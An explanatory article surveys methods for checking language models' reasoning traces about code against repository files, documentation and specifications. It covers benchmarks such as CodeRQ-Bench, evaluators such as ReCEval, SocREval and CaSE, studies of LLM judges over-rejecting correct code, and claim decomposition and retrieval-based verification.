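# Checking AI Reasoning Against Code, Documentation and Specifications

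## What it means to check a model's reasoning against evidence

Before writing code, a language model usually writes out steps in which it restates the task, picks an approach, recalls how the functions it needs behave, and works toward an answer. These steps are its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People read traces to decide whether to trust the code that follows, but there are too many to read them all, so researchers have built automatic methods to score them. Any such method is called an evaluator. An LLM judge is an evaluator that is itself a language model, prompted to return a score or a verdict.

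Here is an invented case. Someone files an issue report asking a backup program to list a project's three latest backups. The model writes:

1. The repository already has a helper, `find_backups`, which returns a project's backups sorted by the date they were made, newest first.
2. Taking the first three with a Python slice is safe even if the project has only one backup, because a slice that runs past the end of a list raises no error.
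3. Nothing in the issue excludes failed backups, so the code needs no filter.

It then produces one line of code, `return find_backups(project)[:3]`.

Suppose the helper actually sorts by file name, in reverse alphabetical order, and every backup's file name happens to begin with the year, month and day. The code returns the latest backups and passes its tests. The first step of the trace is still false, and the mistake will cause problems for anyone who renames a backup file or relies on the same belief about the helper elsewhere.

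### Right code, wrong reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, counted how often a model writes code that passes its tests after a wrong reasoning trace. They gave 341 tasks from open-source Python projects to three reasoning models (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1), which produced 1,023 pairs of trace and code. The code passed its tests in 210 pairs, and in 25 of those (11.9%) the trace was wrong. Gemini wrote 18 of the 25 and o1 wrote seven. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models do not follow their own steps strictly and can use what they know to repair a flawed step when they write the code. The backup example shows that code can also pass because a false belief happens to do no harm.

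The opposite mismatch was more common, with failing code accompanying 56 (23%) of the 241 traces that the annotators accepted as correct. The paper's text gives 18.5%, which doesn't match its own table. The models date from December 2024 and January 2025, so the rates are old, but whether code passes tests and whether the reasoning is sound are still different things to measure.

How far judgments of a model's reasoning differ from its code's test results depends a good deal on the tasks. On 111 feature requests from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues, the annotators accepted 21 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and rejected 90, and 14 of the accepted 21 came with failing code. On 230 functions from another collection, CoderEval, the labels for the same model match the test results in every case, with 70 correct traces that came with passing code and 160 incorrect traces that came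 with failing code. Later studies reuse both sets, but an evaluator can do well on the CoderEval traces just by spotting code that will fail, so a good score there is weaker evidence that it can judge reasoning than it seems.

### The task, and two ways of doing it

*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the evaluation task precisely. The evaluator receives a task description q, a trace C = (s₁, …, sₙ) of n steps, and the model's output o. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the reasoning is to be correct. The score does not measure whether the code works. It also does not measure whether the written steps are the ones that produced the code inside the model, which is a separate problem with its own literature.

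To test an evaluator, people first have to decide which traces are correct. Li and colleagues built two sets of traces, and three experts labelled each trace independently, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Their rules are strict about unsupported claims. For example, a trace about finding bugs is incorrect if it relies on unstated assumptions about specifications, libraries or inputs, or if it attributes behaviour such as sorting or filtering to code that does not do it. The backup trace is incorrect under that last rule, regardless of what its code returns.

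An evaluator that has only the issue, the trace and the line of code would probably miss the error and give the trace a high score. `find_backups` sounds like a function that returns the newest backups first, each step follows from the one before, and the code does what the steps describe. This is a plausibility judgment, in which the evaluator scores each claim by how right it sounds and looks nothing up. In evidence-grounded verification, the evaluator fetches relevant outside material and judges the claim against it. Here, the evaluator would open the file that defines `find_backups`, read the line that sorts by file name, and lower the trace's score.

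A judge that only reads a trace for plausibility can still catch arithmetic slips, contradictions, and conclusions that do not follow. It may also have learned from training how Python slices behave. But it cannot reliably settle an external claim, meaning a statement whose truth depends on something outside the trace and the task text. The clearest case is a claim about a helper that exists only in one private repository, because the judge has not learned about it from training. Li and colleagues found that existing evaluators tend to accept external claims.

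They list three sorts of material that an evaluator might consult, and the backup trace happens to need all of them.

- Repository context is the files, definitions, callers, tests and configuration around a piece of code. It can settle what the project's own names refer to and what the existing code does, such as how `find_backups` sorts.
- Documentation can settle what a library or a language promises to the people who use it, such as what a slice does at the end of a list.
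- A specification is whatever states what the code should do: the task text, an issue report, a written contract or tests. It can settle whether a requirement exists, such as whether the user wants failed backups in the list.

One kind of evidence cannot substitute for another. The source of `find_backups` shows how it sorts, but not what the user wanted. Evidence can also be relevant without settling the question. Nothing in the invented issue excludes failed backups, but that doesn't mean the user wants to see them. A careful trace would have included a note that the issue leaves this open.

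### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator can miss an error by passing wrong reasoning or a wrong patch (a proposed change to a repository's files), or raise a false alarm by rejecting correct reasoning or a correct patch. When an evaluator gives scores between 0 and 1, someone has to pick a cut-off for passing. Li and colleagues used the midpoint of each evaluator's range and counted a score at or above it as high.

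Counts like these depend heavily on the cut-off and the mix of traces. Of the 111 SWE-bench traces, 21 are correct and 90 are incorrect, so a useless evaluator that rejects every trace would still agree with the annotators 81% of the time and never miss an error. An evaluator that gives every correct trace 0.9 and every incorrect trace 0.8 would separate the two groups perfectly, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would miss all 90 incorrect traces.

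AUCROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC, needs no cut-off because it depends only on how the scores rank the traces. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace in which the correct trace has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. With 21 traces of one kind and 90 of the other, there are 21 × 90 = 1,890 pairs. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The evaluator with 0.9s and 0.8s scores 1, which accurately describes its ranking but doesn't help in choosing its cut-off.

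Many papers also report Somers' D, an older measure of how well two orderings agree. When the labels take only two values, it carries the same information. Let c be the number of pairs that the evaluator ranks rightly, d the number it ranks wrongly, t the number of ties, and n = c + d + t the total. SAS's *Alternative Equation Formats*, a page from the manual of a statistics package, gives both formulas:

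AUCROC = (c + t/2) / n

Somers' D = (c − d) / n

Doubling AUCROC and subtracting 1 gives (2c + t − n) / n. Since n = c + d + t, this equals (c − d) / n, which is D. So D = 2 × AUCROC − 1, and guessing, which has an AUCROC of 0.5, has a D of 0.

D counts only pairs whose labels differ. Because each label is either "correct" or "incorrect", these are the same 1,890 pairs that AUCROC counts. The figures Li and colleagues report for an evaluator called SocREval on the SWE-bench traces are consistent with this, with an AUCROC of 0.5778 and a D of 0.1556. That is equivalent to ranking about 1,092 of the 1,890 pairs correctly, compared with 945 for guessing. D and AUCROC can each be calculated from the other, so AUCROC alone is enough.

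This number is unstable on a set this small. Each of the 21 correct traces is in 90 pairs, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the number by 90/1,890, or nearly five percentage points.

### History

The earliest automatic scores for model-written reasoning compared it with explanations that people had written for the same problem, by counting shared words or measuring similarity of meaning. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended this into a suite of 18 metrics, some of which need a human-written reference while others need only the problem text. One metric that needs only the problem text turns each reasoning step and each sentence of the problem into a vector, finds the sentence closest to each step, and averages the closeness over all the steps. The paper also lists types of error and defines a factual error as information that does not match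 the input.

That definition suits a word problem, where the text contains everything the solver needs. It is much less useful for code. The issue text contains nothing the metric can compare with the claim that `find_backups` sorts by date, so a true claim about the helper would score no better than a false one. Even on the tasks Golovneva and colleagues had in mind, real mistakes were harder to detect than planted ones. When they deliberately corrupted correct reasoning, their best metric for each dataset reached a D between 0.79 and 1. On model-written reasoning that experts had judged, the best D ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, even taking the maximum over metrics and error types.

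The next evaluators dropped human references because a problem usually has more than one valid solution. Li and colleagues describe three of these evaluators. ReCEval (2023) tests whether steps contradict one another and whether each adds information. SocREval (2024) has a language model write its own answer before it grades the trace. CaSE (2025) scores each step for relevance and coherence, using only the question and the steps before it. All three were built for general reasoning, such as arithmetic and common-sense questions, and none of them looks up outside information.

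Another line of research, automated fact-checking, had meanwhile centred on looking things up. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims, by having people extract facts from Wikipedia and alter many of them. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". The system had to find the relevant passage itself, whereas earlier tasks had supplied a passage and asked whether a sentence followed from it. The baseline retrieved documents, picked sentences from them, and then classified the claim. It chose the right label 50.91% of the time, against about 33% for guessing. When Thorne and colleagues also required the right evidence for supported and refuted claims, the figure fell to 31.87%. So in roughly a fifth of all cases the system reached the right verdict without the right evidence, the same problem as in the backup code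 example.

For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", annotators could find a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. The guidelines still favoured the third label, "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has a model use outside evidence to criticize its own work. The model drafts an answer, queries a search engine or runs a program, writes a critique that includes the results, and revises the answer. On one set of open questions, this raised ChatGPT's F1, a measure of word overlap with the accepted answer, from 64.3 to 74.9. In a control, the model followed the same steps but made up the search results itself, and its F1 reached 67.3. An older model, text-davinci-003, did not improve in the control (58.6 before, 58.3 after) but reached 64.9 with real search. The tool helped less on grade-school mathematics, where ChatGPT went from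 72.5% to 78.2% with a code interpreter and to 77.0% without one. This is roughly what one would expect if outside evidence helps most when the question does not already contain the information needed to answer it.

The models in those experiments are long obsolete, but work on smaller current models points the same way. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) tested models on questions whose answers require combining facts from several passages. Models that checked their own steps did slightly worse than models that checked nothing, 75.2% against 76.7% on average. A separate verifier, trained to compare each step with the passages before the model wrote the next one, raised accuracy by 8.8 points over the strongest alternative. But each question came with ten passages, which always included the necessary ones. An evaluator of code usually has to work out which claims to look up and where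 to look.

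## Why evaluators accept plausible but unchecked claims

Li and colleagues built CodeRQ-Bench to test how well existing evaluators handle code. It contains 732 reasoning traces across four datasets, and people have labelled each trace correct or incorrect.

| Dataset | What the model had to do | Traces | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | Write a function for an open-source Python project | 230 | 70 | 160 |
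| SWEbench-RE | Add a feature that a GitHub issue asks for | 111 | 21 | 90 |
| ClassEval-RE | Summarize a Python method | 139 | 112 | 27 |
| DebugBench-RE | Decide whether a short program has a bug | 252 | 153 | 99 |

The first two datasets are the DeepSeek-R1 traces from Zhang and colleagues. For the other two, Li and colleagues dropped methods of fewer than five lines and programs whose only bug was a syntax error, then had GPT-4o do the remaining tasks. Three experts labelled these new traces. Before any discussion, their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.91 for ClassEval-RE and 0.95 for DebugBench-RE. They had to settle disagreements on only six ClassEval-RE traces and nine DebugBench-RE traces.

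Those figures don't cover the two older datasets, which had different annotators. When Zhang and colleagues' annotators examined traces with failing code, they could see the reference solution and the test results, including error messages. This probably helps explain why the CoderEval labels match the test results exactly. It also means the annotators had information that an evaluator never gets.

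### How three evaluators produce a score

Li and colleagues ran ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE on all four datasets. The three work quite differently.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, treat a trace as an informal proof. A parser cuts each step into short claims and sorts them into premises and a conclusion. A second model, trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, estimates the probability that the conclusion follows from the premises beside it. It also estimates how likely the conclusion is to contradict anything in the problem or in earlier conclusions. The third measure is informativeness, which is how much the step raises the log-probability of the final answer:

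gain = log p(answer | earlier steps and this step) − log p(answer | earlier steps)

On each measure, the whole trace gets the score of its worst step. Li and colleagues averaged the three measures into one number.

*SocREval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) prompts GPT-4 to answer the question itself, analyse the given response using its own answer, and then rate the response from 1 to 5. The researchers took these stages from the Socratic method but left out another Socratic strategy, elenchus, because their datasets never required evidence from outside the supplied context. They noted that elenchus might matter for tasks that do require such evidence.

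In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE). A judge rates each step on relevance, meaning whether it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherence, meaning whether it follows from the earlier steps. The judge cannot see later steps, so a good ending cannot make an early mistake look harmless. In Li and colleagues' version, the judge also decides whether each step is correct, and the trace gets a score out of three.

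ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE all beat earlier methods on the problems they were designed for. ReCEval reached a Somers' D of 0.89 at detecting made-up statements that Prasad and colleagues planted in chains of science facts. SocREval raised GPT-4's correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.58. With GPT-4o as the judge, CaSE agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on whether a step of a maths solution was correct.

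They did much worse on code. ReCEval's AUCROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.56 across the four datasets, and SocREval's from 0.57 to 0.59. CaSE was close to guessing on three of them (0.52, 0.49 and 0.52, in the order of the table) but reached 0.68 on DebugBench-RE. It may have done best there because the bug-finding tasks are puzzles that come with their full text and the whole program, which gives the judge nearly everything it needs. However, the summarization tasks also supply the code, and CaSE was close to guessing on those.

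### The misjudged cases

With their midpoint cut-off, Li and colleagues found 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms, or 1,069 misjudged cases in total. If each evaluator scored each trace once, there were 2,196 verdicts, and nearly half were wrong. The evaluators passed 63% of the incorrect traces and rejected 34% of the correct ones, so missed errors didn't outnumber false alarms simply because there were more incorrect traces.

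To find the causes, GPT-5.2 then wrote a diagnosis of each case based on the task, the trace, the output and the evaluator's intermediate results. It summarized each diagnosis in two to four short labels. An embedding model grouped similar labels, and GPT-5.2 merged the groups into five causes. A case can have more than one cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Evaluators | Missed errors | False alarms |
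|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of evidence | The evaluator does not look up facts that the verdict depends on | All three | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Ambiguity | The evaluator does not notice that the task leaves something open, or how the trace handles it | All three | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Combining scores | One misjudged step sinks a good trace, or good steps hide a fatal error | ReCEval, CaSE | 24.7% | 75.3% |
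| Self-written reference | The evaluator compares the trace with its own answer | SocREval | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Misreading code | Tools made for ordinary prose misinterpret statements about code | ReCEval | 9.0% | 91.0% |

In the first row, 85.4% of the cases that GPT-5.2 labelled as lacking evidence were missed errors, and the rest were false alarms. By comparison, 66% of all misjudged cases were missed errors. The 85.4% is not the share of all mistakes caused by lack of evidence. SocREval and CaSE, the two evaluators that use a language model as the judge, account for about 86% of the cases in that row.

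ReCEval tends to make the opposite error, giving low scores to correct reasoning. One trace correctly described how to split a version number such as "3.11" at the dots, convert the pieces to integers and return them as a tuple. ReCEval gave it 0.21 out of 1, apparently because its inference model classified instructions like "split", "convert" and "return" as possible contradictions. ReCEval also gives a low score to any conclusion that does not strictly follow from its premises. Prasad and colleagues chose this rule to catch invented facts, but it also penalizes true statements about a library, which often don't follow from the surrounding text.

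CaSE produced some odd false alarms as well. It marked 16 of the 18 steps in one correct trace as fully right and gave zeros to the other two, which were only section headings. The trace got one out of three. (Li and colleagues write in one place that CaSE averages its steps, but in this example a single failed step is enough to fail the whole trace.)

The percentages in the table are rough. People reviewed 65 of the 1,069 cases and found the diagnosis and labels valid in 61. But the reviewers started from a diagnosis that GPT-5.2 had already written, and it's easier to agree with a plausible diagnosis than to come up with the right one. The prompt also included the question of which capability the evaluator lacked, which made it almost certain that GPT-5.2 would name one. The counts of missed errors and false alarms are more reliable, because they depend only on the evaluators' scores and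 the human labels.

### Missing facts and shared guesses

An evaluator that cannot look anything up is likely to miss errors, because what it reads can be identical whether a claim is true or false. Suppose the backup program from the previous section has two versions that differ only in `find_backups`, which sorts by date in one and by file name in the other. The same issue, trace and line of code could come from either version, but the trace is right about only one of them. An evaluator that reads only those three things has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same score (or, if its answers are partly random, the same spread of scores).

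Such an evaluator can at best estimate how often a function with that name sorts by date. This estimate is its prior, meaning what it believes before it looks. If 95% of these functions sort by date, a well-calibrated evaluator would give the claim a probability of 0.95 and accept it. It would be right 19 times out of 20, and each of its mistakes would be a false claim that it accepted.

The model that wrote the trace also had a prior, and it probably made the claim because that prior favored it. The false claims in a trace are therefore often plausible, and a judge trained on much the same text will tend to find them convincing.

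Missing facts are common in the benchmark's data. Zhang and colleagues' annotators attributed 27.4% of the faults behind DeepSeek-R1's failures on CoderEval to functions or other dependencies that the prompt didn't mention, and another 12.7% to parameters that it didn't explain. One task was to check whether an optional module written in C was available, but the prompt never named the module. The model's code used a placeholder, `c_optimizations_module_name`, and failed. An evaluator that receives the same prompt also lacks the module's name.

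SocREval's method of writing its own answer first can make matters worse. In one CoderEval task, the model had to write a method called `get_silent_args`. The description says that the method takes "the received arguments" and returns a list of the names of the "silenced" ones. It doesn't say what makes an argument silenced. DeepSeek-R1's trace has five steps:

1. Assume that the arguments come from `argparse`, Python's standard module for reading command-line options, and convert them to a dictionary.
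2. Go through the names and values.
3. Check whether each value is `False`.
4. Collect the names for which it is.
5. Return the list.

The third step contains the error. With `argparse`, a value can be `False` because that is the default or because the user didn't type the option, so `False` doesn't show that anyone silenced anything. SocREval's own answer also converted the arguments to a dictionary and kept the names whose value was `False`. SocREval then gave the trace 5 out of 5.

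Agreement between two answers is good evidence when the answers are independent. Here both models had filled the same gap with the same guess, so their agreement mostly showed that the guess was natural. The code that defines the project's options, or the code that calls the method, might have shown what "silenced" meant. In another missed error, about Python's `logging.shutdown`, the public documentation contained the missing fact.

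Small doubts also add up over a long trace. Suppose, for illustration, that a trace makes ten external claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A judge that considered the claims one at a time would pass them all, but about 40% of such traces would contain a false claim.

Multiplying the probabilities would make the judge's score more accurate but would not identify which traces are wrong. With ten claims the product is above 0.5, so a judge with a cut-off of 0.5 passes every such trace. With 14 claims the product is 0.49, so the judge rejects every such trace, including the nearly half that contain no false claim. Real claims are rarely independent, since several may rest on the same belief about one function, so the chance that all ten are true would usually lie between 60% and 95%.

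### When judges reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that language models often reject correct code, so they are not always lenient judges. The researchers paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of over 700 short programming tasks from three collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Five models then had to judge, without running the code, whether each solution met its written requirement.

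Jin and Chen used three prompts. In the first, they asked only for a yes or a no. In the second, they also asked for an explanation, and in the third, they asked for an explanation and a corrected version whenever the answer was no. The table shows the results on HumanEval. Each cell gives the percentage of correct solutions the model rejected (false alarms), followed by the percentage of buggy solutions it accepted (missed errors).

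| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

Every model rejected more correct solutions with the longest prompt than with the shortest. GPT-4o changed most. On HumanEval, the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 43 to 120, while the number of buggy solutions it accepted fell from four to zero. The average of its acceptance rate for correct solutions and its rejection rate for buggy ones fell from 86% to 63%. On MBPP, the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

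Evaluators aren't always biased toward accepting claims. With the shortest prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy QuixBugs programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones.

Some of these rejections may be reasonable. Jin and Chen treat the published solution as correct, but a short requirement can be ambiguous, and a model that interprets it differently will reject the official answer. This may partly explain why Claude, with the shortest prompt, rejected 58.5% of the correct solutions on MBPP, compared with 26.2% on HumanEval. The models are also one or more generations old, so the exact rates matter less than how they changed with the prompt.

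Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by their main objection. In 48% the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as `<` where the code needed `≤`), and in 12% it misread the requirement. Over-correction therefore has a good deal in common with the missed errors above, because the judge accepts its own objection, which is a claim about what the code does or what the task requires, without checking it.

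Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on tests. They reversed the verdict if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something. On HumanEval, this cut the average false alarm rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3%. Missed errors rose slightly for most models because some buggy programs pass the available tests.

An evaluator can correctly reject a program but misdiagnose the bug. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanations described the right symptom 98% of the time but the right kind of bug only 59%.

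Whether a judge tends to pass or reject thus depends a good deal on the model, the prompt and the material. Telling it to be more suspicious may well reduce missed errors, but it would still receive identical input for both versions of the backup project and would presumably reject the trace in both.

### Better judging without looking anything up

Letting a judge reason before it answers can improve its accuracy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Turning on thinking mode raised the accuracy of the largest, 4-billion-parameter model by 10.5 points and took about 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. Thinking helped most on the benchmark's reasoning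 tasks, where accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric did better than thinking (95% against 88%).

This result need not conflict with Jin and Chen's finding that asking for explanations made some judges worse, because their prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. In thinking mode, the analysis comes first and can change the verdict. However, RewardBench doesn't test claims that depend on an outside fact, and thinking longer about the name `find_backups` would not show how the function sorts.

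Another approach is to get more information from the judge's scores. A judge usually reports only the most likely score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5, a normal judge reports 4 and this method gives 4.4. The method also judges three criteria separately: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. It repeats each judgment several times and averages the scores across criteria and repetitions.

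They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They measured how often the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one.

- Moving from the coarsest scale to 20 levels raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Judging 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%.
- Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them alone.

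These are real gains, but they come from using the judge's existing beliefs more efficiently. Kwok and colleagues write that a finer scale "does not grant the verifier any new information about the trajectory". Repetition has a similar limit. If σ² is the variance of a single judgment and the K judgments are independent, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + σ²/K

More repetitions shrink the second term but not the first. If a judge wrongly treats `find_backups` as sorting by date, it will do so on most of its 16 attempts.

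Kwok and colleagues also compared their judge with a perfect one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues, three models attempted each issue and the judge chose among the attempts. The models solved 76.1% of the issues on average. The judge's choices solved 78.2%, and a perfect judge's would have solved 84.4%, so the judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. On Terminal-Bench, with five attempts per task, the average was 83.1%, the judge reached 86.5%, and a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%.

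Unlike the evaluators in CodeRQ-Bench, their judge read the agent's whole record of work, including the results of the commands it ran. In one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the successful agent had run the old and new queries on the real database and compared the results, while the other had tested only on a database it had made itself. The judge could see this difference because the agents had already gathered the evidence. Over 100 repetitions, a judge using an ordinary five-point scale gave the two attempts the same score 88 times, while the averaged score on a 20-level scale favoured the successful one 77 times.

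Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of better judging on coding traces, comparing several methods that all use GPT-4o-mini. A plain judge scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on the four datasets. In a debate, one copy of the model attacks the trace, another defends it and a third decides. This method scored 0.61 on ClassEval-RE but slightly worse than guessing on the other three datasets.

They also tested VERA, their own evaluator, with its web search switched off, leaving a strict ten-point rubric and a penalty for traces that handle an ambiguous task badly. This version scored 0.65 on CoderEval-RE, 0.63 on ClassEval-RE and 0.67 on DebugBench-RE, so better prompting and scoring can clearly help without retrieval. But it scored 0.48 on SWEbench-RE, compared with 0.64 with search. That dataset has only 21 correct traces, so neither number is precise.

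GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. A current model would know far more about public libraries and would probably catch many of the false claims that these judges accepted. It might do well on SWEbench-RE without searching, because the issues come from popular open-source projects whose code it is likely to have seen in training. A good score there would therefore be weak evidence of how well it would do on a private repository.

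## Picking out the claims that need outside evidence

An evaluator that can look things up needs to go through a trace and list the claims that outside evidence could confirm or refute, along with where to check each one.

One trace in CodeRQ-Bench shows what such a list might contain. The task was to write `_inline_r_setup`, a Python function that adds settings to code in R, a statistical language. According to the task description, these are settings that can only be made once R has started. DeepSeek-R1's trace puts the settings before the user's code and lists three "common examples": a default CRAN mirror (the server that R downloads packages from), no warnings and no graphics. The model's code then makes exactly those three settings.

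| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The settings run before the user's code | The trace itself, which puts them first in the combined text |
| Some settings have to wait until R has started | The specification, since this is in the task description |
| `warn=-1` hides warnings and `device=NULL` turns off graphics | R's documentation |
| This project needs these three settings | The repository, if callers or tests show what the function has to set |
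| The project's users would rather not see warnings | Possibly nothing, if no file or issue mentions it |

Li and colleagues count the trace as wrong because it uses particular settings that the task never specified. The mistake is in the fourth row, but that claim doesn't appear in the trace's sentences, which list some common settings and then use them. The claim about `device=NULL` appears only in the code. An evaluator that copied out the trace's sentences and checked each one would miss both claims.

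Researchers have tried splitting the text into small claims, checking each step as the model writes it, and letting the judge decide when to search. Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking and question answering, so it may not carry over fully to code.

### Splitting text into atomic claims

An atomic claim is a short statement of a single fact. Splitting a claim into atomic claims is useful because a judge can accept the whole claim when only part of it is supported. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third. The first step of the backup trace contains three atomic claims: the helper exists, it returns the project's backups, and it sorts them by date. The source code supports the first two and contradicts the third.

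*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces a claim extractor called Claimify. For each sentence, a language model removes anything nobody could verify, resolves ambiguous words using the surrounding text, and splits what remains into claims. If it can't resolve an ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence. This avoids checking the wrong claim, but an evaluator of code would probably want to keep such sentences, because a vague statement about what the user wants may well be where the reasoning went wrong.

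Claimify and three other claim extractors were tested on answers written by Microsoft's Copilot. Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable information, and the others' covered between 56.1% and 92.2%. The extractor with the highest coverage also explicitly included about 80% of the unverifiable information, compared with 11% for Claimify.

Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. For example, "With `reverse=True`, Python's `sorted` puts the largest number first" becomes false if the split drops "With `reverse=True`". To measure how often lost context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with all its context restored, searched the web separately for each version, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Some of those differences may come from the separate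 searches rather than the wording.

It is much less clear whether splitting claims makes the final verdict more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which tested claims about numbers, splitting them into sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some sub-questions drew the model away from the central fact.

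The rule for combining verdicts also affects performance. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight drop when a claim passes only if every atomic part has support. Some drop is to be expected, because each extra part is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 46% of traces made up of 20 true claims.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suggest that results are mixed because splitting a claim helps only if each part comes with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether the original rumours were true. Its scores are reported as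 macro F1, which gives true and false rumours equal weight.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
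| Sub-claims with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

The best score is an upper bound, because the human labels reveal much of the answer. The last two rows are closer to practice, and in them matching evidence to sub-claims made a large difference. But people did that matching by hand, whereas an evaluator of code would have to find the right lines for each claim itself.

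### Checking each step as the model writes it

SAFE, the verifier that Kwon and colleagues built in 2026, has the model write one small claim at a time, so there is no finished text to split. (An unrelated fact-checker from 2024, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is also called SAFE. It splits finished text into atomic claims and searches the web for each.)

Each step must correspond to a triple of two entities and a relation, such as a film, "directed by", and a person. The verifier reads the question, the supplied passages and the steps so far. It checks, in this order:

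1. whether the step moves the reasoning forward, rather than repeating something or going off topic;
2. whether the passages support its entities and relation;
3. whether any new relation it infers follows from earlier ones;
4. whether the final answer follows from the steps.

If a step fails, the verifier names the type of error, explains it and suggests a correction. The model can then retry up to three times. The suggestion matters more than the explanation. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, explanations alone gave 77.9% accuracy, while suggestions alone gave 85.4%, the same as both together.

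In one example, a model that checked its own work took a date of death from a passage before it had established who directed the film. SAFE rejected that step because the link between the film and the director was missing. A checker that looked only at whether the date was true could have passed it.

SAFE helped most on MuSiQue, the benchmark with the longest chains of reasoning, where average accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. Stronger models gained less. On 300 questions from three benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, although GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with SAFE on the MuSiQue questions.

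Those tests supplied all the necessary passages. In another test, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from every question and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Accuracy was 44.9% without a search and 85.8% with one. They didn't compare this with searching for the original question, so it is hard to tell how much the verifier's queries contributed.

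SAFE checks every step, so it can't miss a written claim because it wasn't selected. But its triple format would be awkward for code. "This loop stops early if the list is empty" is harder to express as a triple than "`find_backups` sorts by date". An evaluator that receives a finished trace could still check each step, but by then the model has already built on its mistakes.

### Letting the judge decide when to search

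The judge in VERA, Li and colleagues' evaluator, searches the web when it finds a technical claim that it identifies as needing a check, rather than making a list of claims. Searching only when needed can save a lot of work. In *FIRE*, by Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), a model either gives a verdict or searches again after each search, depending on its confidence. FIRE was slightly more accurate than other fact-checkers, and it cut the cost of running models by a factor of 7.6 and the cost of searches by a factor of 16.5.

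The trouble is that false claims often sound right, so a judge that searches only when it has doubts will tend to skip them.

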